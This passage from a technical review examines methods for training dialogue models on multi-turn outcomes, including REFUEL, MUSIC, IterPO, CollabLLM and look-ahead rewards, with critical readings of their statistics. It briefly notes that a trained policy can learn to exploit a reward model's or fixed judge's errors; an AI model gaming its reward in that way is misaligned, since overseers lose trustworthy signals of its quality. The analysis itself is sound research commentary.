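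Chen and colleagues found that modelling preferences about turns captured human judgements better than modelling preferences about whole conversations. Training on either kind of preference also helped to predict the other kind of judgement, and training on conversations helped to predict judgements of turns more than the reverse. They suggest that judgements of whole conversations reflect a person's stable, overall preferences, while judgements of turns depend more on the moment. A simpler explanation may be that judgements of turns are easier to predict, so any model would score better when tested on them.

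They also trained models on the first few turns of conversations and tested them on later ones. Training on more turns improved the predictions, but it helped less when the test turns were further from the training turns. A score fitted to judgements of short conversations may therefore not work on long ones.

Turn ratings can't simply replace conversation ratings either, because Chen and colleagues also describe conversations where the individual answers scored well but the assistant drifted from what the user wanted and skipped essential steps.

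AI judges would be cheaper than thirty annotators, but the six models Chen and colleagues tested, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, were poor substitutes. They gave the same score as people 61–67% of the time for individual turns and 51–57% of the time for whole conversations. These rates overstate how well the models did, because a judge can often match people by repeating the most common score. The correlations between the models' scores and people's averaged only 0.18–0.24 for turns and 0.09–0.19 for conversations.

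The models did no better at choosing between two items. They agreed with people 50–54% of the time on turns and 51–55% on whole conversations, where chance is 50%. The drop from turns to conversations therefore appears only in the ratings. These models are old, and judging images may have made the task harder than judging text. Still, the result is a reason to check any AI judge against people on whole conversations, even one that does well on single replies. Chen and colleagues report 75% consistency for a judge trained on their own data, so human labels seem to help.

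### Adding pairs that differ over several turns

In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to do without human judgements of whole conversations. They observe that standard preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs and longer conversations that differ only in the last reply. A reward model trained on these pairs gets plenty of conversation history as input, but is never trained to judge which of two histories went better.

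Their method builds such pairs automatically. It cuts an existing conversation at a random turn and continues it in two branches for up to five more turns, with Gemini 1.5 Pro playing both user and assistant. In the branch labeled preferred, the assistant answers normally. In the other, it invents a request similar to the user's latest one and answers that instead. The invented request doesn't appear in the transcript, so the assistant seems fluent and willing but keeps misunderstanding the user.

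The two branches share a prefix, and the user reacts to each separately, but a normal policy continues one and a sabotaged policy continues the other. The pairs are therefore no use for estimating the value of the reply that opened a branch. They are meant only to teach the reward model what a worse conversation looks like.

The researchers added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 from Skywork, a public preference dataset, and trained a nine-billion-parameter reward model on the mixture. They trained another model on the Skywork pairs alone. For the main test, an assistant held 1,000 three-turn conversations with a simulated user. It wrote two, four or eight candidate replies at each turn, and the reward model picked which one to send. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared the finished conversations, judging each pair in both orders. It preferred the conversations guided by the reward model trained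 on the mixture, generally by a wider margin when there were more candidates.

The new pairs didn't harm the judgement of single replies. On RewardBench, a test of mainly single-turn comparisons, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. Most of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 78.6% to 82.5%. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly, from 91.9% to 91.6%.

The RewardBench result is the more independent of the two, because in the conversation test Gemini 1.5 Pro generated the extra training pairs, simulated the user and judged the outcome. The augmented model may partly have learned Gemini's preferences. The experiments also didn't test a model trained with 31,000 extra ordinary pairs. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so the baseline went through its smaller dataset about 2.2 times and the augmented model through its larger one about 1.5 times. Some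 of the improvement could therefore come from more varied data. Picking the best of eight replies is also a weaker test of a score than reinforcement learning, where a policy may learn to exploit the score's errors.

The reward model also learns a fairly coarse distinction from the sabotaged branches, in which the assistant repeatedly answers the wrong question. In the trip example, the assistant understands the question but gives the itinerary too soon. Li and colleagues don't test whether a reward model that recognises the first fault also recognises the second.

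Longer histories alone seem to add little. In one experiment, He and colleagues built preference pairs in the same way for prompts with a single user message and for prompts with several turns of context. Both replies in a pair followed the same history, so nothing in the data showed how a reply would affect the rest of the conversation. DPO training on the multi-turn prompts raised the score on the second turn of MT-Bench by 0.7 points but did not improve scores on single-turn benchmarks. He and colleagues suspect that current benchmarks give too little weight to longer conversations. This is true of MT-Bench, which has only two turns and a fixed second message.

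## Training by regression on pairs of completed branches

To improve a dialogue model with a score for whole conversations, the developer has to work out which replies contributed to the score. REFUEL ("regressing the relative future"), a method from Gao and colleagues, does this with pairs of branches. The current policy talks to a user until the conversation ends. The software then returns to one of the policy's turns, where the policy writes a second reply and continues to the end. A reward model scores both conversations, and training adjusts the policy until the change in the two replies' relative probability matches the difference between the scores.

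For long conversations, reinforcement learning usually trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate continuation values. If the critic is another language model with billions of parameters, training takes much more memory and becomes less stable. REFUEL needs no critic, because the policy's own probabilities can represent the values, much as they represent the reward in DPO.

### From continuation values to a loss

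Let $\pi_t$ be the policy at the start of training round *t*. At each prefix *s*, the developer wants a new policy that chooses replies with high continuation values but stays close to the old one:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[Q^{\pi_t}(s,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_t(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

Here 1/η does the job that β did in earlier formulas, so a small η means small steps. The reference is the latest policy, whereas DPO and ordinary RLHF keep the same reference throughout. The solution has the same form as before, with the continuation value in place of the reward:

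$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q^{\pi_t}(s,y)}}{Z(s)}.$$

*Z*(*s*) is the sum of the numerator over every possible reply, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. There are far too many possible replies to compute it. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$Q^{\pi_t}(s,y) = \frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} + \ln Z(s)\right].$$

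The unknown term depends only on the prefix. For a second reply *y′* to the same prefix it is the same, so it cancels when we subtract one value from the other:

$$Q^{\pi_t}(s,y) - Q^{\pi_t}(s,y') = \frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} - \ln \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y' \mid s)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s)}\right].$$

The developer can compute the right-hand side for any candidate policy. Nobody can observe the left-hand side, but the difference between the final scores of two completed branches, *h* and *h′*, equals it on average. REFUEL therefore trains the new policy to predict that difference:

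$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} - \ln \frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s)}\right] - \big[r(h) - r(h')\big]\right)^{2}\right].$$

A noisy score difference can replace the true difference in Q because the loss is squared. The mean is the prediction that minimizes average squared error, so the noise averages out as the data grow. For the trip replies, a squared loss on the final scores therefore converges to the full gap of 2.3, while the Bradley–Terry fit shrinks it to 0.92.

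Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. The current policy talks to the user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. It writes two independent replies there and continues both branches to the end, with the user responding in each.
3. The reward model scores the two finished conversations.
4. After collecting many such pairs, the developer minimises the loss. The result is the policy for the next round, which generates new pairs.

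The pairs still have to meet the conditions for a fair comparison, because REFUEL will faithfully learn any bias in them.

### How many pairs the trip needs

In the trip example, the final score of the question branch minus that of the itinerary branch is 5, 0, −1 or −6, with probabilities 0.56, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06, which gives a mean of 2.3. If the policy initially sends each reply half the time and η is 1, the ideal update raises the probability of asking the question to 91%. If η is 0.1, one round raises it only to 56%, and ten rounds raise it to 91%, provided the rest of the conversation goes as before.

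The difference has a standard deviation of about 3.3, so a single pair gives little information. Averaging *n* independent pairs divides the standard deviation by √*n*, so about 44 pairs bring the standard error down to 0.5. The noise also makes the training loss hard to interpret. Before the update, the average loss on these pairs is 16.3. A perfect update lowers it only to 11.0, the variance of the difference, because no policy can predict the random variation between branches.

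REFUEL completes one pair per sampled conversation, rather than 44 for each prefix, and relies on the network to average over thousands of similar requests. A network that memorised individual pairs would learn the chance variation in each one. For example, after a pair with a difference of −1, it would cut the share of questions from 50% to 27%.

Each of the 44 pairs must also contain one itinerary and one question. The policy writes both replies, so if it asks a question only 10% of the time, 18% of pairs will contain one of each, and the developer will need about 240 pairs to get these 44. If it asks 1% of the time, the developer will need about 2,200.

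Gao and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the update favours each reply in proportion to how far its score exceeded its partner's. Subtracting the partner's score removes noise from the difficulty of the request, but not from chance after the branch point.

### The guarantee and its two assumptions

Gao and colleagues prove that REFUEL can do about as well as any comparison policy $\pi^*$ that its training data cover. The first assumption is that each regression succeeds on average. Over the prefixes and replies that the current policy produces, the new policy's log-ratios must predict differences in Q with a mean squared error of at most ε. The second is coverage, which means that the prefixes and replies typical of $\pi^*$ must not be too rare under the policies that generate the data. Two numbers, $C_s$ for prefixes and $C_y$ for replies, give the largest ratio between the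 two probabilities. If *J* is a policy's average final score, *H* the number of turns and *T* the number of rounds, at least one round's policy satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) \le O\!\left(H\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T}} + H\sqrt{C_s C_y\, \varepsilon}\right).$$

Making the first term ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds, and the experiment with a simulated user ran for two rounds. The theorem also starts from a policy that picks replies at random, while the experiments start from a capable chat model.

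Coverage is the more demanding assumption in a long conversation, because the ratios multiply from turn to turn. If each of five replies is ten times more likely under $\pi^*$ than under the training policy, the product $C_s C_y$ is 100,000, and the error term grows by a factor of about 316. So if a policy almost never asks for dates, there is little assurance that it will learn what a good questioner would do. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind don't explore strategically and shouldn't be expected to match the best possible policy.

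Pairs make the first assumption easier to satisfy. Suppose two replies are both worth 1, but a simple model can only give them opposite values. It can't predict 1 for both, but it can correctly predict a difference of 0 by giving both a value of 0. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that predicting differences requires weaker conditions than predicting values.

More recent work suggests that a developer may be able to preserve coverage instead of assuming it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies the single-turn version of this loss, with both replies coming from the current policy. It proves that when the reference moves to the latest policy each round, training can reach nearly the best possible reward, and how much training this takes depends on how readily the starting model produces the best replies. With a fixed reference,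 a basic reinforcement learning method can fail. In the paper's counterexample, the starting model gives the best reply at least one time in six, yet training drives that reply's probability close to zero while the average reward rises. Recovering it can take exponentially many steps.

Huang and colleagues' proof for this loss covers only single replies and a simplified class of models, and they leave conversations for future work. Their advice to take small steps and update the reference often still makes sense for the trip example. Suppose the policy can't yet use dates well, so the question is worth 4.0 and the itinerary 4.5. With η at 1, one round cuts the share of questions from 50% to 38%. If pairs from the second turn meanwhile teach the policy to use dates, the question becomes worth 6.8, and the next round raises its share to 86%. With η at 10, the first round cuts the share below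 1%. Only about one pair in 75 then compares the two openings, so the policy has little chance to learn that asking is now better.

### Training on the policy's own prefixes

REFUEL is also meant to correct covariate shift, which can be large. Suppose the assistant opened with a question in 5% of the old trip conversations, and the trained policy does so in 91% of new ones. Prefixes in which the user has just answered a question are then about 18 times as common when the policy is used as in the old data. REFUEL closes this gap by having each round's policy write the assistant's side of the prefixes.

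The correction is incomplete in two ways. If the developer collects a large batch before each update, the policy becomes less likely during training to produce the prefixes it generated. The user's side of the conversation can still differ from what real users write.

### Conversations with a simulated user

For the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on opening requests from UltraInteract, a dataset with many reasoning problems. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model simulated the user, and ArmoRM, a public reward model, scored the conversations. Each round used about 64,000 conversations of one to five turns.

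REFUEL is designed to learn from later turns, but many of these pairs had none. The software first picked the length of the conversation at random and then picked the branch point within it, so about 46% of the pairs branched at the last turn and compared only single replies. Of the pairs that branched at the first turn, 44% came from one-turn conversations. This could greatly reduce the measured advantage of clarifying questions. In the trip example, suppose a conversation that stops after the question scores 2, and any longer one gets the usual averages. The question then scores 2.5 lower than the alternative in 44% of first-turn pairs and 2.3 higher in the rest, so its average advantage falls from 2.3 to 0.2.

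For the test, each model held 500 five-turn conversations with the simulated user, and GPT-4 compared them with conversations from the original eight-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won at each turn. The models in the first four rows were trained with the squared loss of REBEL, the single-turn method that REFUEL extends, so they differ from REFUEL mainly in their training data.

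| Training data | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prefixes and old replies, last turn | 51.6 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| Old prefixes, new replies, last turn | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Old prefixes, new replies, any turn | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Own prefixes, last turn | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
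| REFUEL after two rounds (own prefixes, any turn) | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no further training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

Training entirely on old conversations left the model worse than it started. REFUEL had the best average of the trained models, and most of its advantage came after the second turn. The 70B model was well ahead at first and still ahead on average, but REFUEL beat it by 4.2 points at turn 4 and 3.2 at turn 5. With 500 conversations, the standard error is about 2.2 points for each win rate and can be about 3 points for the difference between two, so REFUEL's late leads are only suggestive. The 70B model's decline from 70% to about 55% is much too large to be chance.

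The middle rows help separate the effect of on-policy prefixes from that of training on more than the last turn. Switching from old prefixes to the policy's own raised the average by 2.7 points when training used only the last turn, and by 2.5 when it used any turn. Switching from the last turn to any turn added 2.7 points with old prefixes and 2.4 with the policy's own. On these averages, the two changes seem about equally useful, and their effects seem roughly additive.

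At turn 5, however, the prefixes seem to matter more. With the policy's own prefixes, training only on the last turn already reached 57.8%, and REFUEL added less than a point. Gao and colleagues also tried versions of these baselines with DPO and with RLOO, another reinforcement learning method. The effects went in the same directions but varied in size. Training on any turn instead of the last raised RLOO's average by 5.9 points and DPO's by only 1.1.

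The comparison of prefixes is flawed because the conversations also differed in length. With old prefixes, 54% of conversations had one turn and only about 3% had five. With the policy's own prefixes, each length made up about 20%. Some of the late advantage may therefore come from practice with longer conversations, regardless of who wrote the prefixes.

Gao and colleagues partly address this by weighting the test results to match the conversation lengths in the original dataset. REFUEL still comes first, but its lead over training on any turn with old prefixes falls from 2.5 points to 0.7. Among the models trained only on the last turn, the one with old prefixes now does better, by 55.6% to 54.2%. Reweighting can't show what either model would have learned from the other's mix of lengths, so a fair test would train both on equally long conversations.

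### User questions fixed in advance

The second experiment took the user's messages from existing datasets, Anthropic's conversations and UltraInteract, instead of simulating a user. These messages stayed the same whatever the assistant wrote, but the policy still had to continue conversations that contained its own earlier replies. A different public reward model provided the scores. Training updated the policy after every 32 pairs, so the prefixes came from a more recent version of it. GPT-4 compared the trained policy's whole conversations with the original model's, again on 500 test examples per dataset.

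| Training data | Win rate, Anthropic (%) | Win rate, UltraInteract (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old prefixes, last turn | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| Old prefixes, any turn | 78.6 | 34.4 |
| Own prefixes, last turn | 80.2 | 73.4 |
| REFUEL (own prefixes, any turn) | 82.8 | 79.6 |

REFUEL won on both datasets, by a small margin on Anthropic's. The strangest result is that the model trained on any turn with old prefixes collapsed on UltraInteract, as did the RLOO version, which fell to 33.3%. GPT-4's preferences can't explain this, because the reward model's average scores for these two models also fell below zero, while its averages for the other models were between 0.78 and 0.93.

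Gao and colleagues don't explain the collapse, and poor performance in long conversations can't account for all of it. About 59% of the UltraInteract conversations have only one user message. If the test examples have a similar mix, a model that won 70% of these short conversations and lost all the longer ones would still score about 41%, so the collapsed models must have become worse at single replies too. Two different training methods failed in the same way, which suggests a problem with the data or set-up they shared. The result is therefore poor evidence that old prefixes are harmful in general, especially since training on any turn with old prefixes helped in the simulated conversations.

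REFUEL's 6.2-point lead over training on the last turn with its own prefixes also calls for caution, because part of it may come from variation between training runs. The two methods train on the same kind of pair in one-turn conversations. If they did equally well on those conversations, REFUEL would need to lead by about 15 points on longer ones to produce the overall gap, which is possible.

Fixed user messages can also stop making sense when the assistant's answer changes. In one UltraInteract example, the user's second message lists errors in particular steps of the assistant's answer, but it was written about a different answer. The assistant then has to apologise for mistakes it may not have made.

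### What the judges could miss

All these win rates come from GPT-4's judgments, not human ratings. A different model scored the training conversations, which makes it less likely that REFUEL won merely by fitting the judge's biases. But ready-made reward models may be weak at scoring whole conversations, for the reason Li and colleagues gave, and REFUEL passes any such weakness on to the policy.

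Correctness needs a separate check, because a judge who rewards a smooth conversation may overlook errors like those in the published examples. One request asks for the least number of square tiles that will cover a floor measuring 847 by 777 centimetres. The largest tile that fits exactly is 7 centimetres wide, so the answer is 121 × 111, or 13,431. The REFUEL model misread the width as 877 centimetres and answered 933. Gao and colleagues present the conversation to show that REFUEL is more concise than the other models and doesn't repeat calculations, which is true. The four other models they show also got the first answer wrong. In another example, the REFUEL model correctly calculates a population of 1.4 million, then gives it as 14 million in its next reply and keeps using the wrong figure.

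The simulated user was also a poor test of planning. Its instructions were to read the conversation, pretend to be the user and write the next question. It had no goal, no dates or budget to reveal, and no way to leave satisfied or annoyed. The experiment can therefore show that REFUEL handles follow-up questions better, but it doesn't test whether REFUEL learns to ask for missing information. Gao and colleagues list the simulated user and the five-turn limit among the study's limitations, and suggest bringing people into training and testing on a public chat platform.

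### Doing without the second branch

*MTSA* (2025) adapts REFUEL's loss to train models against attacks that unfold over several messages. Gao and colleagues did not compare REFUEL with PPO, the best-known method that uses a critic, because they considered the extra network impractical for long conversations. *Turn-PPO* (2025) applies PPO to multi-turn agent tasks by treating each whole reply as one action, so a comparison with REFUEL now looks feasible.

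Getting the second branch is a bigger obstacle for companies with real users, because those users can't go back to an earlier turn and forget what happened next. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) propose IterPO, which needs only logged conversations. After each period of use, the developer trains a model to estimate Q by predicting the final outcome from a prefix and the reply that followed it. The policy then writes several new replies to each logged prefix, and ordinary single-turn reinforcement learning favours those with the highest estimates. Nobody has to continue the conversations from these new replies. If the estimates are exact and the new replies have at least as high an average Q as the old ones at every prefix, the new policy is at least as good over the whole conversation.

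The drawback is that the estimates have to generalise. Two branches contain different replies to the same history, but a log contains only one reply per prefix, so the model has to infer from other conversations what a different reply would have led to. If the travel assistant nearly always sends an itinerary, the log contains too few replies that ask a question to estimate the value of asking one. Jiang and colleagues suggest collecting more varied replies, for example by prompting the assistant to vary its tone and length, but then the developer has to correct for the data coming from a different policy.

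The IterPO experiments used six negotiation games, with one copy of a seven-billion-parameter model as the assistant and another simulating the user. Training ran for four rounds of 400 conversations per game. On new scenarios, IterPO had the best results in five of the six games, though in one of them it beat single-turn training by only 0.55 to 0.54. In a game about dividing a set of items, it scored 0.70, compared with 0.58 for single-turn training and 0.52 for the original model. Training with PPO on the same logged batches left the model's performance about the same.

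The method suits negotiations because the final deal gives a clear score, but a travel conversation would still need a reward model or a human rating. Jiang and colleagues did not use REFUEL as a baseline, so it is unclear how much accuracy a developer loses by replacing the second branch with a prediction.

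## Training on replies scored by look-ahead

REFUEL continues both branches until the conversation ends, which takes a lot of computing when conversations are long. Look-ahead methods stop after a fixed number of turns, called the window. The model writes several candidate replies to the same message, the software continues each one to the end of the window with a simulated user, and a judge scores the result. Training then favours the replies that scored better. A short window saves a lot of computing but introduces an error. Gao and colleagues rely on the difference between two completed branches being correct on average, but a score taken after two turns leaves out whatever happens from the third turn on.

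### Scoring a reply by the next few turns

In CollabLLM, the method of Wu and colleagues, each reply gets a multiturn-aware reward, their name for an estimate of its continuation value. The score of a conversation *t* with a user whose goal is *g* has three parts:

$$R^*(t \mid g) = S(t, g) \;-\; \min\big[\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}(t),\, 1\big] \;+\; J(t).$$

*S* measures how well the assistant's latest solution matches a reference answer. The middle term penalises the text that the user has to read and write, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). *J* is an AI judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as engagement. With the values of λ that Wu and colleagues chose, the penalty reaches its maximum at 10,000 tokens for documents and at 2,000 for code and mathematics. Their best model for mathematics still wrote about 2,400 tokens per conversation, so extra words no longer increased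 the penalty by the end of a typical conversation.

The software looks two turns ahead and averages over three such continuations. A turn is a user message plus the assistant's answer, so scoring one reply takes 12 extra messages. In the trip example, the first turn after the clarifying question would contain the user's dates and the resulting plan, and the second would contain the user's reaction to the plan.

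Wu and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. In the first, the user wanted a document like one of 100 articles from the website Medium, and the score was BLEU, which measures overlap in wording with the original article. The other two used 600 programming problems, scored by whether the code passed its tests, and 200 hard mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini could see the target but was told to start with vague requests, make occasional mistakes and end the chat when satisfied.

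The training data for each task came from 500 simulated conversations. At every turn, the software ranked the candidate replies by reward, stored a better and a worse one as a preference pair, and continued the conversation from the better one. Wu and colleagues then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in four ways. The table compares the four resulting models with the original model and with the original model prompted to ask questions. All figures are percentages.

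| Model | Documents (BLEU) | Code (passed) | Mathematics (correct) | Interactivity on the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46, 22, 44 |
| Prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62, 34, 46 |
| Imitation of top-ranked replies | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 68, 42, 58 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 78, 41, 52 |
| DPO, data generated in advance | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 82, 47, 50 |
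| DPO, data generated during training | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92, 52, 60 |

Wu and colleagues report that task performance improved by 18.5% on average over the better baseline and interactivity by 46.3%. These figures are relative, so the 32% improvement in mathematics is a rise from 12.5% to 16.5%. That is eight more correct answers out of 200, which could easily be chance. But all four trained models beat the prompted one on all three tasks, so chance is unlikely to explain all the gains.

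The rise in interactivity is much larger but means less, because the judge's instructions reserve the top mark for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", and training had rewarded a rating of the same kind. Asking more questions is useful only if they are needed. On a separate set of questions about short texts, the model trained on code asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the original model. But it failed to give a direct answer to 28% of the clear questions, up from 10%.

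To test whether looking ahead helped, Wu and colleagues compared several rewards on the document task. Windows of one, two and three turns all led to better results than rewards for the immediate reply, even when the immediate reward had the same three components. Longer windows generally did better, but Wu and colleagues chose two turns to limit computation.

### Trying the trained model on people

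The study with real users had 201 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with the original model, the prompted model or CollabLLM, without knowing which model it was. They first answered a few questions about their topic, so they started with only a rough idea of what they wanted, and then talked to the assistant for at least eight turns.

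Wu and colleagues report that satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model. This is apparently a difference in percentage points, since 56.9% of participants using CollabLLM rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those using the original model. The percentages fit groups of about 60 people, which makes the standard error of the difference about 9 points, so the gap is just large enough to be convincing. More participants also found CollabLLM highly engaging (63.8% against 42.6%).

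Participants spent 10.4% less time with CollabLLM than with the original model, and 15.6% less than with the prompted one. Sessions averaged 28 minutes, so the first difference is roughly three minutes. Everyone had to complete at least eight turns, so CollabLLM's users must have taken quicker turns or stopped sooner after the eighth. One user of the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". CollabLLM's users liked being made to think, but one said it had asked for information they had already given.

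This is good evidence that people preferred the trained assistant. It's weaker evidence that look-ahead helped, because nobody in the study used a model trained on immediate rewards. The paper compares the two kinds of training only with simulated users.

### Looking ahead over repeated rounds

Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tree Optimization*, compared training with and without look-ahead over seven rounds. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. Their procedure for generating preferences has six steps:

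1. The therapist model writes several replies to the patient's last message.
2. The software starts a branch from each reply.
3. The patient and therapist models continue each branch for a fixed number of messages.
4. An AI judge scores every branch.
5. The software records the highest-scoring reply as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.
6. The conversation continues from the preferred reply, and the process repeats.

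They discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.1, trained the therapist on the rest with DPO, and used the new model to generate the next round's pairs. They tried look-ahead depths of 0 and 5 messages. The 5 messages are three from the patient and two from the therapist, which is close to CollabLLM's two turns. The table gives each model's average score in 96 test conversations.

| Depth | Before training | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
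|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.45 | 3.66 | 3.59 | 3.68 | 3.78 | 3.61 | 3.64 | 3.57 |
| 5 | 3.45 | 3.71 | 3.79 | 3.87 | 3.79 | 3.94 | 3.88 | 3.98 |

Baruch and colleagues compared the best model trained without look-ahead (depth 0), from round 4, with the best model trained with it, from round 7. The differences in overall score (p = 0.08) and in patients' satisfaction with the session weren't statistically significant. Only the working alliance, meaning the patient's relationship with the therapist, was significantly better with look-ahead (p = 0.03). That comparison favors depth 0, whose scores fell after round 4. After seven rounds of each, the model trained with look-ahead scored 0.42 higher overall, a gap of more than four standard errors. Look-ahead may therefore help more over repeated rounds of training than in the first round, where it added only 0.05. But the results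 seem to come from a single training run at each depth, and another run might have peaked at a different round.

A more serious problem is that GPT-3.5, an old model even for this literature, played both the patients and the judge, in training and in the test. Baruch and colleagues reply that a model can learn to exploit any fixed automatic judge, whoever plays the patient. I agree, but that is a reason to use a different judge for the finished models. They do cite a check that found a moderate correlation between the judge's ratings and human ratings.

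The questions are also odd. The working-alliance questionnaire, which produced the only significant result, asks whether the therapist shared its feelings and whether it took charge of the conversation. A language model can easily claim to have feelings, and taking charge is a strange thing to count in a therapist's favor when the method is built around the client.

Picking the highest- and lowest-scoring replies can create a false preference between equally good replies, and look-ahead makes this worse because luck in the continuations affects the scores. If four replies are equally good, the highest score will still beat the lowest by about two standard errors on average. When the continuations vary a lot, that gap will pass any modest threshold. A developer can catch many of these false pairs by continuing both replies again and keeping the pair only if the same reply scores higher again.

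### How far to look

Few researchers have compared several look-ahead windows. Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026) did so in *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* for NeMo, a method for training assistants that give emotional support. Their simulated user has an emotional state and a way of thinking about the problem. The reward for a reply is the improvement in both after a fixed number of turns, weighted by what the user needs at that moment, since a very upset person may want comfort before advice.

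NeMo trains on groups of four replies instead of pairs. It uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that raises or lowers a reply's probability depending on whether it scored above or below its group's average. A look-ahead window of two turns worked better than one of one or three turns. Bo and colleagues explain that a shorter window misses delayed effects, while a longer one adds noise from later replies and changes in the user's state.

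Looking two turns ahead worked substantially better than looking one turn ahead. On a combined measure of the user's improvement, the model scored 73.5 after supervised training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 75.4 when rewards were based on the next turn alone, and to 79.1 with two turns of look-ahead. The standard deviation across three training runs of the full method was about 0.8, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the same simulator supplied both the rewards and the test scores. Four human annotators generally preferred NeMo's conversations to those of an earlier method, but they didn't compare different lengths of look-ahead.

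Three turns hurt NeMo, although longer windows generally helped CollabLLM. One possible reason is that CollabLLM averages three continuations per reply while NeMo's formula uses one, so luck in the third turn affects NeMo's rewards more. The difference in tasks may also matter. In CollabLLM, a draft that was good after two turns will probably still be good after three, whereas the mood of NeMo's simulated person can change with every message.

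A long window doesn't have to be noisy if the developer can describe the state of the conversation simply. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took real requests to a commercial assistant and removed information from them, so they knew which facts were missing. A simulated user reveals a fact only when the model asks about it. Before training, the software maps the possible conversations as a graph where each point is the set of facts revealed so far. Asking about budget and then dates leads to the same point as asking in the other order, so the graph is much smaller than a full tree.

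The value of a question has two parts. The immediate part counts the new facts the question brings out, up to a limit. The look-ahead part is the average score of several paths through the graph to the end, with each path scored by the quality of its final answer minus a penalty for each turn. Following a path through a finished graph takes almost no compute because it requires no new messages.

Removing the look-ahead part barely changed how many facts the trained model obtained per question, but its final answers got worse. F1, which here measures how well the answers covered the user's full request, fell from 0.64 to 0.58 on moderately vague requests and from 0.67 to 0.60 on very vague ones. Zhang, Bao and colleagues conclude that the model had begun to favour questions with an immediate benefit over questions that led to a better answer. When trained with both parts, the model asked questions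 on about 90% of vague requests and only 5% of complete ones. Prompting the same model to ask questions made it do so on 43% of complete requests.

They did not compare different depths, and their simulated user always answers a relevant question, so they regard the gains as an upper limit. The method also needs a fixed list of missing facts, so its graph can't represent a traveller who discovers halfway through the conversation that they dislike beaches.

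### Predicting the rest from old conversations

A developer can avoid choosing a window by learning the continuation value from finished conversations. IterPO, described in the last section, does this. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF*, the ICLR 2026 presentation of the work, calls the method Iterative GRPO and applies it to conversations modelled on sales.

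A ten-turn log gives ten examples, one for each reply, and each example includes everything that followed the reply. These examples need no extra messages, whereas CollabLLM needs 12 for each candidate. But chance affects how the rest of each conversation goes, and the network has to average out that effect across similar cases. Jiang and colleagues warn that this could be harder in very long or unpredictable conversations.

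The experiments still reduce the influence of distant events, but gradually, by multiplying the final reward by 0.9 for each additional turn. A deal worth 1 counts as 0.9 when it takes two turns and 0.66 when it takes five. This rewards speed, which suits a negotiation but could discourage useful questions elsewhere. In the trip example, an extra turn would cut the question's value from 6.8 to about 6.1, which is still above the itinerary's 4.5, but a question with a smaller advantage might score below the alternative.

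In two of the six games, the trained negotiators learned some tactics that help only later, revealing their own priorities less often and giving way on minor points to gain on major ones. IterPO did best in every game but one, where it scored 0.45 and a simpler method that only learned which conversations had ended in a deal scored 0.54. Jiang and colleagues add that the starting model must reach enough agreements for the model of Q to learn much from the log.

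### Contrasting the endings

Another alternative keeps the branches but puts them near the end. In *BranPO*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) train agents that answer difficult questions by searching for information over several steps. They let the agent finish, then go back to one of its last steps and sample new endings. They look for an ending with the opposite result, such as a correct answer where the original was wrong, and discard endings with the same result.

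The method works only if late decisions can change the result. Zhao and colleagues took agents back to the point just before their final answer and let them continue 32 times. When a question counted as solved if any of the 32 attempts succeeded, the agents solved 10 to 25% more questions than they did with a single attempt. They had often gathered enough information to succeed and then failed to use it.

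For a shared beginning *B*, a successful ending $C^+$ and a failed one $C^-$, training changes the policy in the direction

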